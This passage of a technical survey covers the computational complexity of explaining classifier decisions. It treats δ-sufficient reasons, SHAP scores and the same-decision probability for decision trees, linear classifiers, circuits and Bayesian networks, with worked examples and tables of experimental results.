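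If the split number is at most a constant c, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimum δ-sufficient reason. It works up from the leaves and stores the best share attainable below each node, for every number of fixed features and every choice of which shared features to fix. Each node has at most 2^c such choices. The two branches below a node interact only through the shared features, so the algorithm can combine their stored results.

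The other kind of tree is *monotone*, meaning that changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. For monotone models, releasing features one at a time does lead to a subset-minimal set at every δ. The procedure takes polynomial time if counting does, so it is also efficient for monotone FBDDs.

The college admissions classifier is monotone, so we can run the procedure on the decision to admit Susan. With δ = 0.9, we can release her lack of work experience, her first-time application, her rich hometown and her high grades. Only the exam remains, and its share is 15/16, since an applicant who passed it is rejected only if all four other features are 0. Releasing the exam too would lower the share to 15/32, so the explanation "she passed the exam" is subset-minimal. A sufficient reason would also have to mention her grades or her hometown.

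Monotonicity does not make the minimum easy to find. At δ = 1 that problem is NP-hard even for monotone trees.

### What a solver can do with small trees

The search may still succeed on ordinary trees despite its worst-case hardness, so Arenas and colleagues also wrote it as a logical formula for a SAT solver. The formula has one variable per feature, recording whether we fix it. It counts the completions that end at each leaf with the right label, adds these powers of two in binary, and compares the sum with δ times the total number of completions.

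They tested this on trees that classify rectangles in 5 × 5 images as tall or wide. Each entry in the table is an average over three images of tall rectangles.

| δ | Pixels fixed, tree with 40 leaves | Time | Pixels fixed, tree with 50 leaves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 s | 2.7 | 2.0 s |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 s | 5.0 | 7.2 s |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 10.3 s | 7.0 | 26.6 s |
| 0.95 | 7.0 | 16.4 s | 7.7 | 33.1 s |
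| 1 | 10.0 | 0.05 s | 8.3 | 0.04 s |

Lowering δ from 1 to 0.95 shortened explanations by three pixels on the smaller tree and by less than one on the larger tree, but the searches took several hundred times as long. The searches at δ = 1 are fast because they need no arithmetic, since the formula only has to encode that no completion reaches a leaf with the wrong label.

That simpler formula also scaled to handwritten digits with 784 pixels. For a tree with 500 leaves that recognises the digit 1, the smallest sufficient reasons averaged 43.6 pixels for positive images and 5.8 for negative ones, and each took at most a few seconds to find. For δ below 1, the largest images tested had 25 pixels.

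On trees with 20 or 30 leaves, the smallest explanation at δ = 0.6 was empty, because the share of completions that preserve the output was already at least 0.6 with nothing fixed. An empty set meets the definition but explains nothing, so anyone choosing δ should check that it is well above the share with nothing fixed.

### Linear classifiers are hard to count on but easy to search

With linear classifiers, by contrast, we know which sets to try, but computing a share exactly is #P-hard. Subercaseaux and colleagues show that, as a result, we can't compute the exact size of a minimum δ-sufficient reason in polynomial time unless every #P function can be computed in polynomial time too.

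Suppose the prediction is 1 and the sum exceeds the threshold by m. Flipping a feature lowers the sum by the feature's score, so a completion keeps the prediction if the scores of the features it flips add up to at most m.

Suppose we have fixed a feature with score 2 and left one with score 5 open. If we instead fix the 5 and leave the 2 open, the same coin toss that decided whether to flip the 5 now decides whether to flip the 2. The total then falls by 3 or stays the same, so every outcome that kept the prediction still keeps it, and the share can't fall. The best set of k features is therefore the k with the highest scores, which leaves d + 1 candidate sets instead of 2^d.

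In the five-feature example, we therefore add the features in the order 1, 3, 4, 2, 5.

| Features fixed | Score of the last one added | Share |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1/4 |
| 1 | 5 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 7/8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | −1 | 1 |
| all | −1 | 1 |

The share never falls as we fix features in this order, although fixing feature 2 on its own lowers it. Once we have fixed every feature with a positive score, flipping the others can only move the sum away from the threshold, so the share is already 1 before we fix any feature with a negative score.

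Because the shares are in increasing order, binary search finds the first one that reaches δ. For δ = 0.8, we test the set of two features, whose share of 7/8 is high enough, and then the set of one feature, whose share of 1/2 is too low. The answer is features 1 and 3.

If the weights are small whole numbers, the knapsack table gives each share exactly, and the search finds a true minimum. For other weights, the algorithm of Subercaseaux and colleagues estimates the shares by sampling. To make borderline cases unlikely, it replaces δ with the random threshold δ*, which lies between δ − ε and δ + ε, and looks for a minimum δ*-sufficient reason.

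Suppose we run it on the example with δ = 7/8 and ε = 0.05. Half the time δ* is below 7/8 and the answer is features 1 and 3. Otherwise the answer is features 1, 3 and 4. Either answer is a true minimum for its value of δ*. The sampling only has to be accurate enough to distinguish δ* from 7/8, and the two are unlikely to be extremely close.

The binary search makes about log₂ d comparisons. In each comparison, the chance that δ* lies within εγ/log₂ d of the true share is at most γ/log₂ d. The algorithm takes enough samples to estimate each share to within the same distance, with a failure probability of γ/log₂ d. Subercaseaux and colleagues show that the whole search succeeds with probability at least 1 − 3γ. Its running time is proportional to d/(ε²γ²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

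This takes polynomial time but can still be slow. For 500 features, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the formula requires about 300 million samples at each of nine steps, and Subercaseaux and colleagues say this case takes a lot of computation. The strict guarantee is the reason for this many samples. Someone who can accept an occasional set that is one feature too large could use far fewer.

The algorithm's size guarantee is also weaker than it may seem, because a small change in δ can greatly change the minimum size. Suppose a classifier has one feature of weight 10,000, 10,001 features of weight 1, and a threshold of 15,001. If every feature of the input is 1 and only the heavy feature is fixed, exactly half of the completions preserve the output. Raising that share to 0.6 requires fixing 26 more features. With a hundred times as many light features, and the heavy weight and threshold scaled to match,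 it would require about 250 instead of 26. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that jumps of almost order √d can occur at any δ and for any increase in δ, however small.

If a subset-minimal set is enough, we can also release features one at a time. For linear classifiers, Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that a δ-sufficient reason is subset-minimal whenever no single feature can be released from it, so the problem in the three-feature example can't occur.

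### Searches without a guarantee on the share

Many people who want short explanations use heuristics. The best known is *Anchors*, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018. It treats the model as a black box, samples modified versions of the input, and looks for a short rule under which the estimated share of unchanged predictions reaches a target, 0.95 by default. Ribeiro and colleagues call this share the rule's precision. Anchors works with any model we can run, but it doesn't guarantee that a rule is the shortest possible or that its true precision meets the target.

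Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, changed the condition for decision trees. They require that a random input should rarely both match the fixed features and get a different prediction. Fixing another feature cannot make this more likely, so releasing features one at a time leads to a subset-minimal set in polynomial time. The same method works for any model on which we can fix features and count quickly.

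However, the new condition doesn't control the preserving share. Any five yes/no features match only 1 in 32 inputs, about 3%, so every set of five passes a limit of 5%, even if most of the matching inputs get a different prediction. In the paper's worked example, the search ends with two yes/no features and a combined probability of 2.7%. Izza and colleagues conclude that the prediction holds for more than 97% of the inputs that match. But only a quarter of all inputs match the two features, so the changing share among them could be up to four times 2.7%, or about 11%.

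The method was compared with Anchors on trees trained on public datasets, and the precision of both was measured with Anchors' own metric. The middle columns of the table show results with a limit of 1% on the combined probability. With a limit of 0, the method returns ordinary sufficient reasons.

| Dataset | Features | Size of sufficient reasons | Size at 1% limit | Precision | Size of Anchors rules | Precision |
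|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 12 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 85.7% | 5.3 | 87.8% |
| allhyper | 29 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 98.4% | 1.2 | 89.5% |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 96.9% | 1.3 | 96.4% |
| fars | 29 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 75.2% | 9.0 | 73.5% |
| kddcup | 41 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 53.7% | 2.6 | 23.1% |

The average for the rules from Anchors reached the 95% target on only one of the five datasets. It fell far short on kddcup, where the method of Izza and colleagues also fell short, averaging 53.7%. These measurements come from the developers of the competing method, though they point out that the choice of metric favours Anchors.

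The column of sufficient reasons may be the most useful. On adult and fars, sufficient reasons were shorter on average than the rules from Anchors, and they hold without exception. The prototype found nearly all of them in under a second, while Anchors took between 0.35 and 10.6 seconds on average. For a decision tree, it therefore makes sense to compute a subset-minimal sufficient reason first and relax the condition only if the result is too long. On ann-thyroid, relaxing the limit to 5% cut the average size to 0.1 features, so most of the explanations were empty.

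### Explaining the whole classifier is easier

Greedily removing features fails for individual decisions because fixing a feature can lower the local share. The global share, which averages over all inputs, never falls when we fix another feature. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues use this to find subset-minimal sets whose global share is at least δ. They start with all features fixed and release them one at a time, always choosing the one whose release lowers the global share least, until any further release would take it below δ.

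In the five-feature classifier with δ = 0.85, this procedure releases features 2, 4 and 5. With features 1 and 3 fixed, the global share is 57/64, about 0.89. Releasing feature 3 as well would lower it to 0.75, and releasing feature 1 instead would lower it to about 0.70. The global share can't rise when we release more features, so no smaller subset of features 1 and 3 qualifies.

The procedure tests at most about n²/2 sets, so it takes polynomial time whenever we can compute the global share in polynomial time. Bassan and colleagues give two settings in which we can:

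- The model is a decision tree and the features are independent, as they are when coin tosses set them. We can then go through all pairs of leaves with the same label and add up the probabilities that an input reaches one leaf and its random completion reaches the other.
- The model is anything that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network, and the inputs come from a fixed dataset instead of the whole input space. The global share is then an average over the rows of that dataset, and the features may depend on each other.

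The corresponding local problems are NP-hard. Arenas and colleagues prove this for trees, even with uniform completions. For neural networks and tree ensembles, Bassan and colleagues prove that finding subset-minimal local sets remains NP-hard when the inputs come from a fixed dataset.

The second setting covers many more models, but its guarantee applies only to the dataset. If the rows are not typical of the model's later inputs, the selected features may determine its predictions less often on those inputs.

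A subset-minimal global set is also not necessarily small or unique. Each classifier has exactly one at δ = 1, but Bassan and colleagues show that for lower values of δ, some classifiers have on the order of 2^n/√n of them, so the set we find may depend on how we break ties.

They approximate the smallest set by starting with no features and repeatedly adding the one that raises the global share the most. For a fixed dataset, and also assuming that the features are independent, they prove that the resulting set is larger than the minimum by at most a constant factor. No such bound exists for the local problem unless P = NP. The constant depends on the dataset and on how much the benefit of fixing one feature depends on which others are already fixed. For example, with the earlier classifier that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, this search can't tell either feature from an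 irrelevant one.

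## How do Shapley values depend on these counts?

The explanations so far list some features and leave out the rest. Many people instead want a score for each feature, and the best known is the *SHAP score*. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in 2017, building on a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint venture's profit among its partners. In the SHAP score, the features are the partners and the classifier's output is the profit.

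Let v(S) be the share of positive completions when we fix the features in S at the input's values. Fixing feature i as well changes this share by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The change depends on which features we have already fixed, so the SHAP score averages it over every set S of other features:

```
score(i) = sum over all S without i of
           |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ·  [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

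The weight is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when we fix all n features in a random order. The score is therefore the average change in the share when we fix i. The feature's value pushes the output towards 1 if the score is positive and towards 0 if it is negative.

Take the classifier "x1 and (x2 or x3)" and the input (1, 1, 1). Three features can be fixed in six orders.

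| Order | Share after each step | Change from x1 | Change from x2 | Change from x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3/8, 3/4, 1, 1 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3/8, 3/4, 1, 1 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3/8, 1/2, 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3/8, 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3/8, 1/2, 1, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3/8, 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Average (the score) | | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

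### The scores reveal the count

Every row of the table starts at 3/8 and ends at 1, so its three changes add up to 5/8, and so do the three scores. The same cancellation happens for any classifier. The scores always add up to the prediction f(x) minus v(∅), the average output with nothing fixed. We can find f(x) by running the classifier once, so exact scores give us the count:

```
number of positive inputs = 2^n · ( f(x) − sum of the scores )
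```

In the example, this is 8 × (1 − 5/8) = 3. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) uses this equation to show that computing exact SHAP scores is at least as hard as counting positive inputs, for any class of models that run in polynomial time. Computing exact scores is therefore #P-hard for linear classifiers, rule sets and neural networks.

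### Averages are enough to compute the scores

The converse also holds for independent features. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that anyone who can compute a model's average output can compute its SHAP scores from polynomially many such averages. This is surprising because the definition for 100 features involves 2^100 different shares.

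The weights depend only on the size of S, so we need only the sum of the shares for each size. To score x1 in the example, we compare the classifier with x1 set to 1, which is "x2 or x3", to the classifier with x1 set to 0, which always outputs 0. Let T_k be the sum of the shares of "x2 or x3" over all sets of k fixed features.

To find these totals, we choose the set at random. For each of the m remaining features, we fix it at the input's value, 1, with probability z/(1 + z), and otherwise toss a fair coin. The feature then equals 1 with probability (1/2 + z)/(1 + z), so the average output E(z) is an ordinary average with biased coins. But this procedure also fixes any particular set of k features with probability z^k/(1 + z)^m, which gives

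```
(1 + z)^m · E(z) = T_0 + z·T_1 + z²·T_2 + … + z^m·T_m
```

The right-hand side is a polynomial in z, and m + 1 values of z are enough to determine its coefficients. For "x2 or x3", m is 2.

| z | Probability of a 1 | Average output E(z) | (1 + z)² · E(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 15/16 | 15/4 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 35/36 | 35/4 |

The first row gives T_0 = 3/4, and the other two rows then give T_1 = 2 and T_2 = 1. When x1 is open, the two versions of the classifier are equally likely, so fixing x1 at 1 changes the average output by half the difference between their averages. The score is ½ × (⅓ × ¾ + ⅙ × 2 + ⅓ × 1) = 11/24, as in the table of orders. With 100 features, computing one score requires 200 averages, 100 for each version of the classifier.

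The method requires averages for biased coins even when the scores are defined with fair ones. These are easy to compute for a decision tree or a circuit, where we only replace 1/2 with another number.

In databases, Shapley values measure how much each stored record contributes to a query's answer. According to *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (2025), counting also determines how hard these values are to compute.

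### Models with easy and hard scores

Linear regression is the simplest case, because it outputs the weighted sum without applying a threshold. Fixing feature i changes the average output by its weight times (xᵢ − 1/2), whatever else we have fixed, so this change is the feature's Shapley value. For the five-feature example with weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) and input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), the Shapley values are 2.5, −0.5, 1.5, 1 and −0.5. They add up to 4, the difference between the input's sum of 6 and the average sum of 2.

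Computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard for a linear classifier with a threshold. It is also #P-hard for *logistic regression*, which uses a smooth curve to turn the weighted sum into a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove the logistic regression result by a reduction from counting the solutions of the number partitioning problem. If the weights are small whole numbers, the knapsack table still gives a linear classifier's Shapley values in polynomial time, because its cells can hold probabilities for biased coins instead of counts.

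For d-DNNF circuits, and so for decision trees and FBDDs, both teams obtain polynomial-time algorithms. Arenas and colleagues avoid the detour through biased coins. At each gate, they store the totals T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on for the features below that gate, and work upwards:

- At an OR gate, they add the totals of its two parts, after making the circuit smooth.
- At an AND gate, k fixed features can be divided between the parts in several ways, so they multiply T_a of one part by T_(k−a) of the other and add up the products for every a.
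- At a NOT gate, they subtract each T_k from the number of sets of size k.

If we count each arithmetic operation as one step, the running time is proportional to the size of the circuit times n². In one of their examples, a conference accepts a paper if it follows the guidelines and either has a deep theoretical result or offers both a new framework and nice applications. A paper with everything except the deep result gets accepted. Its scores are 23/64 for following the guidelines, 15/64 each for the framework and the applications, and −9/64 for the missing deep result. Bertossi and Leon (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, applied this algorithm to binarised neural networks that they had compiled into circuits.

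For a group of trees, the difficulty depends on how we combine their outputs. If we add the outputs, the scores of the individual trees also add up, so the computation stays polynomial for any number of trees. If the trees vote on a label, computing exact scores is #P-hard. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds even when every tree has constant size. Reducing the number of trees does help. For example, three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations of leaves, each of which we can treat as a leaf of one larger tree.

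We can therefore explain the total that a boosted-tree model computes before it applies its threshold, even when explaining the label is infeasible. But a feature can strongly affect the total without moving it across the threshold, so scores for the total may do little to explain why someone got this label.

### Small differences between large shares

Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless NP = RP, a rule set's SHAP scores are harder to estimate than its positive count, which the Karp–Luby method can estimate to any relative error.

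Their first proof adds a new feature x and the rule "x = 1" to an existing rule set, then considers an input where x = 1. Fixing x raises the share of positive completions from v(S) to 1. The score of x is therefore an average of 1 − v(S), the share of completions that no rule matches, and it is 0 only if the original rules cover every input. As with CNF counts, any estimate with a relative error below 100% would have to distinguish zero from non-zero, which is coNP-complete here.

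The trouble comes from subtracting one share from another. If two shares are 0.9990 and 0.9985 and we know each to within 1%, we can't tell which is larger. In this proof, the difference is the number of inputs that match no rule, which the Karp–Luby method can't estimate.

The second proof shows that the difficulty remains even when the score is known not to be zero. It uses only rules of the form "a = 1 and b = 1". The input with all zeros matches none of these rules, so the score of x must be positive. Arenas and colleagues start from a graph and write such a rule for every pair of points not joined by a line. An input that matches no rule then corresponds to a *clique*, a set of points that are all joined to each other, and the score of x is a weighted count of cliques.

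They then replace each point with r copies, all joined to one another. A clique of m points in the original graph produces at least 2^(mr) cliques in the new one. With enough copies, we could tell even from an estimate with a relative error of 99% whether the largest clique has m points or at most m/3, and telling these cases apart is NP-hard.

We can still easily get a small additive error for any model we can run. We draw a random order of the features and a random input, copy into it the explained input's values for the features before i, and run the model with and without the explained input's value for i. The difference between the two outputs is −1, 0 or 1, and its average is the score of i. By Hoeffding's inequality, 73,778 repetitions give an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. That may be too inaccurate for a model with 1,000 features, where a typical score may be around 0.001.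 An error of 0.0001 takes about 740 million repetitions.

Some users only want to know which of two features has the higher score. Arenas and colleagues prove that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can reliably decide this for rule sets unless NP = RP, even if each rule only requires up to three features to be 1. Their proof uses a formula for the difference between two scores:

```
score(i) − score(j) = weighted sum, over all S without i and j, of  v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})
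```

For a linear classifier, the same formula makes it easy to compare two features. Suppose the prediction is 1 and flipping i lowers the weighted sum more than flipping j does. Then no term in the formula is negative, by the swapping argument from the search for short explanations. We can therefore rank the features by how much each flip lowers the sum, even though their scores are #P-hard to compute.

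### Dependent features

If the features depend on each other, v(S) is usually defined as the average output over inputs that agree with x on S, weighted by how common those inputs are. Being able to compute these averages efficiently is then no longer enough to compute the scores efficiently. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the scores can be NP-hard even for a model that outputs one of its features. In their construction, the features follow a naive Bayes model in which that feature is the class. Each v(S) is easy to compute with Bayes' rule, but the score combines the values for exponentially many sets.

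Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the scores is also #P-hard when the averages are taken over a fixed dataset. One pass over the rows gives the average output, but each set S requires an average over different rows, those that match the input on S. Lundberg and colleagues presented the original TreeSHAP algorithm as a fast way to compute exact scores for trees, but Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that, under the usual complexity assumptions, it can't be repaired to do so in polynomial time.

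Other definitions of v(S) avoid this difficulty. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare three:

- *Conditional* SHAP uses only inputs that agree with x on S, as above.
- *Interventional* SHAP draws a complete input from the distribution and overwrites the features in S with the values from x.
- *Baseline* SHAP does the same with a single reference input.

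Conditional and interventional SHAP give the same scores when features are independent, but otherwise they can differ on which features matter. Suppose a model outputs x1, and x2 always equals x1 in the data, with both values equally common. For the input (1, 1), conditional SHAP gives each feature a score of 1/4, because knowing either one is enough to determine the output. Interventional SHAP gives x1 a score of 1/2 and x2 a score of 0, because the model never uses x2.

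The table shows the results for a single prediction. A *hidden Markov model* generates the features one after another from a hidden state that changes along the way. It can represent both independent features and any fixed dataset.

| Model | Distribution of inputs | Conditional | Interventional | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, sum of trees, linear regression | independent features | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
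| Same models | fixed dataset | NP-hard | polynomial | polynomial |
| Same models | hidden Markov model | #P-hard | polynomial | polynomial |
| Vote among trees | fixed dataset | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A decision tree shows why overwriting is easier. For a given reference row and leaf, reaching the leaf requires that a of the features on its path come from x and b others come from the row, while the rest can come from either. The mixed input therefore reaches the leaf exactly when S contains all of the a features and none of the b features. In a random order, a given one of the a features completes this condition with probability (a − 1)!·b!/(a + b)!. We multiply this probability by the leaf's output, subtract a similar term for the b features, sum over all leaves, and average over the rows. This avoids summing over exponentially many sets.

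Marzouk and colleagues point out that TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, two widely used algorithms, typically compute interventional scores, so the hardness of conditional SHAP for trees doesn't apply to those scores. Computing SHAP scores for neural networks remains hard even with a single reference input, as Marzouk and colleagues prove for recurrent networks, among others.

A feature's global score is the average of its scores over all inputs, and it is often no harder to compute than the score for a single input. However, it is uninformative when the features are independent. For every S, the average of v(S) over all inputs is then the model's average output, so every feature gets a global score of 0.

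### Can an exact score mislead?

Huang and Marques-Silva object, in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), that even exact scores can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. A feature is *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason. A classifier with four features is enough to show the problem:

```
feature 1 = 1:  output 1 if feature 2 or feature 3 is 1
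feature 1 = 0:  output 1 if feature 2 is 0 and feature 4 is 1
```

For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 1, and the minimal sufficient reasons are the feature sets {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Feature 4 is irrelevant because the output depends on it only when feature 1 is 0. If each feature is set by an independent fair coin flip, the SHAP scores of the four features are 3/8, 0, 1/12 and 1/24, so the irrelevant feature 4 scores higher than the relevant feature 2.

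The scores can be defended as correct answers to a different question, since they average a feature's effect over all sets of fixed features. Feature 4 gets credit for completions in which feature 1 is 0. Fixing feature 2 raises the share of positive completions by 1/4 if feature 1 is already fixed and feature 3 is not. It lowers the share in some cases where feature 1 is open, and the gains and losses cancel exactly, so feature 2 scores 0. Readers therefore need to know that a score of 0 can hide effects in both directions. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues cite studies in which sufficient and contrastive reasons helped people predict a model's outputs better than additive scores did.

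Switching to another variant of SHAP doesn't solve the problem. Interventional scores are the same here, since the features are independent. Baseline SHAP with an all-zero reference gives 1/2, 0, 1/6 and 1/3, so feature 4 now ranks second.

A more effective reply credits features for making a set sufficient. If we set v(S) to 1 when S is a sufficient reason and to 0 otherwise, the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0. A feature then always gets a positive value if it is relevant and 0 if it is not. However, a set with a share of 99% gets the same v(S) of 0 as a set with a share of 1%. Computing the Shapley values also requires finding which sets are sufficient, and checking even one set is coNP-complete for neural networks.

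## What if the completions are not equally likely?

Uniform counting gives every completion the same weight, so impossible inputs count as much as common ones. Suppose a classifier's features include "is under 16" and "works as a judge". If both are open, a quarter of the completions describe judges under 16, and the classifier's outputs on them affect the share of completions that preserve the original output.

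The choice of weights can matter a lot. In the five-feature example with feature 1 fixed, the preserving share is 1/2. It is 7/8 among completions with feature 3 at 0 and 1/8 among those with feature 3 at 1. If feature 3 is 0 in 90% of real cases, and the other open features still behave like fair coins, the share becomes

```
0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8
```

The new weights also change which explanation is best. When the completions were equally likely, the best pair to fix was features 1 and 3, with a share of 0.875. That share is unchanged, but the share for features 1 and 4 rises from 0.625 to 0.925. Fixing feature 3 now adds little because it would probably be 0 anyway.

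### Independent features with unequal probabilities

*Weighted counting* gives each completion a weight and sums the weights of those that keep the prediction. If the features are independent, a completion's weight is the product of the probabilities of the open features' values. Uniform counting is the special case where every probability is 1/2, so weighted counting is at least as hard for every type of model.

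For decision trees it is no harder. A leaf used to contribute a power of two, and now it contributes the product of the probabilities of the open values on its path. The four positive leaves of the five-feature tree give

```
0.9 × 0.5              = 0.45
0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5        = 0.225
0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5  = 0.1125
0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5  = 0.0125
                 total = 0.8
```

The exact methods for FBDDs, d-DNNF circuits and linear classifiers with small integer weights also work with biased coins, as they did for Shapley values. In an FBDD, for example, a node that tests an open feature gets a weighted average of its children's shares. Sampling also works, and needs no more samples than before.

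We do lose the fast search for short explanations of linear classifiers. Subercaseaux and colleagues could add features in decreasing order of score because any two open features were equally likely to flip. In the example, feature 4 is now a better choice than feature 3 to fix alongside feature 1, even though feature 4 has a score of 2 and feature 3 has a score of 3.

### Counting the rows of a dataset

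A distribution with independent features still includes judges under 16, only with a different weight. To exclude them, we need a distribution in which features depend on each other. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues define the preserving share for any distribution as the probability that a random input gets the prediction f(x), given that it agrees with x on the fixed features. They note that approximating the true distribution is often computationally infeasible, and that a fixed dataset, such as a sample of the training data, can be used instead.

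Counting then takes one pass through the dataset:

```
preserving share = matching rows with prediction f(x) / matching rows
```

A row matches if it agrees with x on every fixed feature. This works for any model we can run, including a neural network.

Fewer rows match as more features are fixed. If the features were independent fair coin flips, each fixed feature would halve the number of matches, so a million rows would leave about 980 after ten fixed features and about one after twenty. By Hoeffding's inequality, we need 738 matching rows to estimate the share in the wider population to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, so we could fix at most ten features. Features in real data are related, which slows the decline for common inputs, but unusual inputs can run out of matches sooner.

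If x is in the dataset and no other row matches, the share is 1 whatever the model outputs. For example, a date of birth and a postcode may identify one person in the data, and they would then count as a sufficient reason for any decision about that person. If x is not in the dataset and no row matches, the share is 0/0, which is undefined.

We can avoid the shortage by using every row and overwriting its fixed features with the values from x, as interventional SHAP does. But if we fix "works as a judge" and overwrite a child's record, the resulting completion again describes a judge under 16.

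### The same-decision probability

A *Bayesian network* can assign probabilities to combinations that no dataset contains. It is a graph of variables in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Chan and Darwiche describe how such a network becomes a classifier if we output 1 whenever the probability of some event reaches a threshold.

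Darwiche and Choi proposed a version of the preserving share for these classifiers in 2010, the *same-decision probability*, and Choi, Xue and Darwiche defined it formally in 2012. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, write it as

```
SDP = sum over h of  [ Pr(d | e, h) ≥ T ] · Pr(h | e)
```

Here e is the observed evidence, h is a possible assignment of values to the unobserved variables, d is the event in question, and T is the threshold. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In this report's terms, e contains the fixed features and h completes them. But the original decision comes from Pr(d | e), so we don't need a full input x. A doctor can therefore use the same-decision probability before ordering a test, to find out how likely the result is to change the diagnosis.

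In one example, two sensors both report an event. The probability of the event is 0.88, above the decision threshold of 0.6. Each sensor may be truthful, stuck on positive, or lying, which makes nine combinations, and the decision stays the same in only four of them. If all nine were equally likely, the probability that the decision stays the same would be 4/9, or 44%. But both sensors are truthful with probability 0.78, and adding the other three combinations that preserve the decision raises the total to 0.975.

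A second example uses four sensors to detect intrusions, with a threshold of 0.55. If the two weaker sensors report an intrusion, the probability of an intrusion is 0.60, but the same-decision probability is only 53%, because the decision stands only if the strongest sensor also reports an intrusion. If the two stronger sensors report one, the probability is 0.74 and no readings from the other two can reverse the decision. However, a probability further from the threshold does not always mean a more stable decision. With other probability tables and a threshold of 0.5, Chen and colleagues find that a decision based on a probability of 0.775 has a same-decision probability of 0.781, while one based on a probability of 0.599 cannot change.

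Renooij (2018), in *Same-Decision Probability*, studies how the quantity responds to changes in the threshold and applies it to explaining Bayesian network classifiers.

#### How hard it is to compute

Choi, Xue and Darwiche proved that the same-decision probability is complete for PP^PP, which is PP with an oracle for PP. The two PPs correspond to two layers of counting. The inner layer classifies a single completion. This is already hard because, as *The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning* (2012) notes, deciding whether a probability in a Bayesian network reaches a threshold is PP-complete. The outer layer adds up the probabilities of the completions that keep the decision. A neural network or a linear classifier needs only the outer layer, because it can classify a single completion quickly.

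In a naive Bayes network, classifying one completion is easy, so the inner layer disappears. But Chen and colleagues prove that computing the same-decision probability is still NP-hard by reducing the number partitioning problem to it, which Shih and colleagues also used.

A complicated distribution can make the share hard to compute even for a trivial classifier. If a classifier outputs one of its input features and we fix nothing, the preserving share is the probability of that feature's value. Under a general Bayesian network, deciding whether this probability reaches δ is the PP-complete problem from the inner layer.

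Counting is easier under simpler distributions. If the inputs to a decision tree follow a naive Bayes distribution, the features are independent given the class. We can therefore do one weighted count for each class and average the results, weighting each by the probability of its class given the fixed features. This takes polynomial time, although Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that computing SHAP scores can be NP-hard under the same distribution.

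Chen and colleagues also give an exact algorithm. It sets the unobserved variables one at a time and tracks the highest and lowest log-odds that the remaining variables could produce. If even the lowest reaches the threshold, every completion in that branch keeps the decision, so the algorithm adds the branch's whole probability to the total. If even the highest falls short, it drops the branch. The table compares the algorithm's running time with the time needed to list every completion.

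| Network | Unobserved variables | Completions | Listing them all | Exact algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 65,536 | 21 s | 0.13 s |
| nav | 20 | 1.6 million | 643 s | 0.18 s |
| chess | 30 | 1.6 billion | over 20 minutes | 15.5 s |

All three are naive Bayes networks, the type on which the method works best. On random networks with 100 variables, 25 of which had to be completed, the method solved more than 70% of the cases within two hours, while listing the completions solved none. It was faster when the threshold was far from the current probability, because it could then settle whole branches early. It still takes exponential time in the worst case.

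### Leaving out unrealistic inputs

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, use a simpler description of what is realistic. Instead of a probability for each input, they assume a *detector* π, a second classifier that outputs 1 for realistic ("in-distribution") inputs and 0 for the rest. They then count only realistic changes:

```
in-distribution changing count = number of completions z with π(z) = 1 and f(z) ≠ f(x)
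```

Suppose that features 3 and 4 of the five-feature example are never both 1 in practice. With feature 1 fixed, the detector accepts 12 of the 16 completions as realistic. Seven of these keep the prediction and five change it, so the share of realistic completions that keep the prediction is 7/12. To get this share, we need to count the accepted completions as well as the ones that change the prediction.

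The definitions of the other explanations change in the same way. A sufficient reason only has to preserve the prediction on realistic completions, so it can be shorter. The smallest realistic change is the fewest flips that produce a realistic input with a different prediction.

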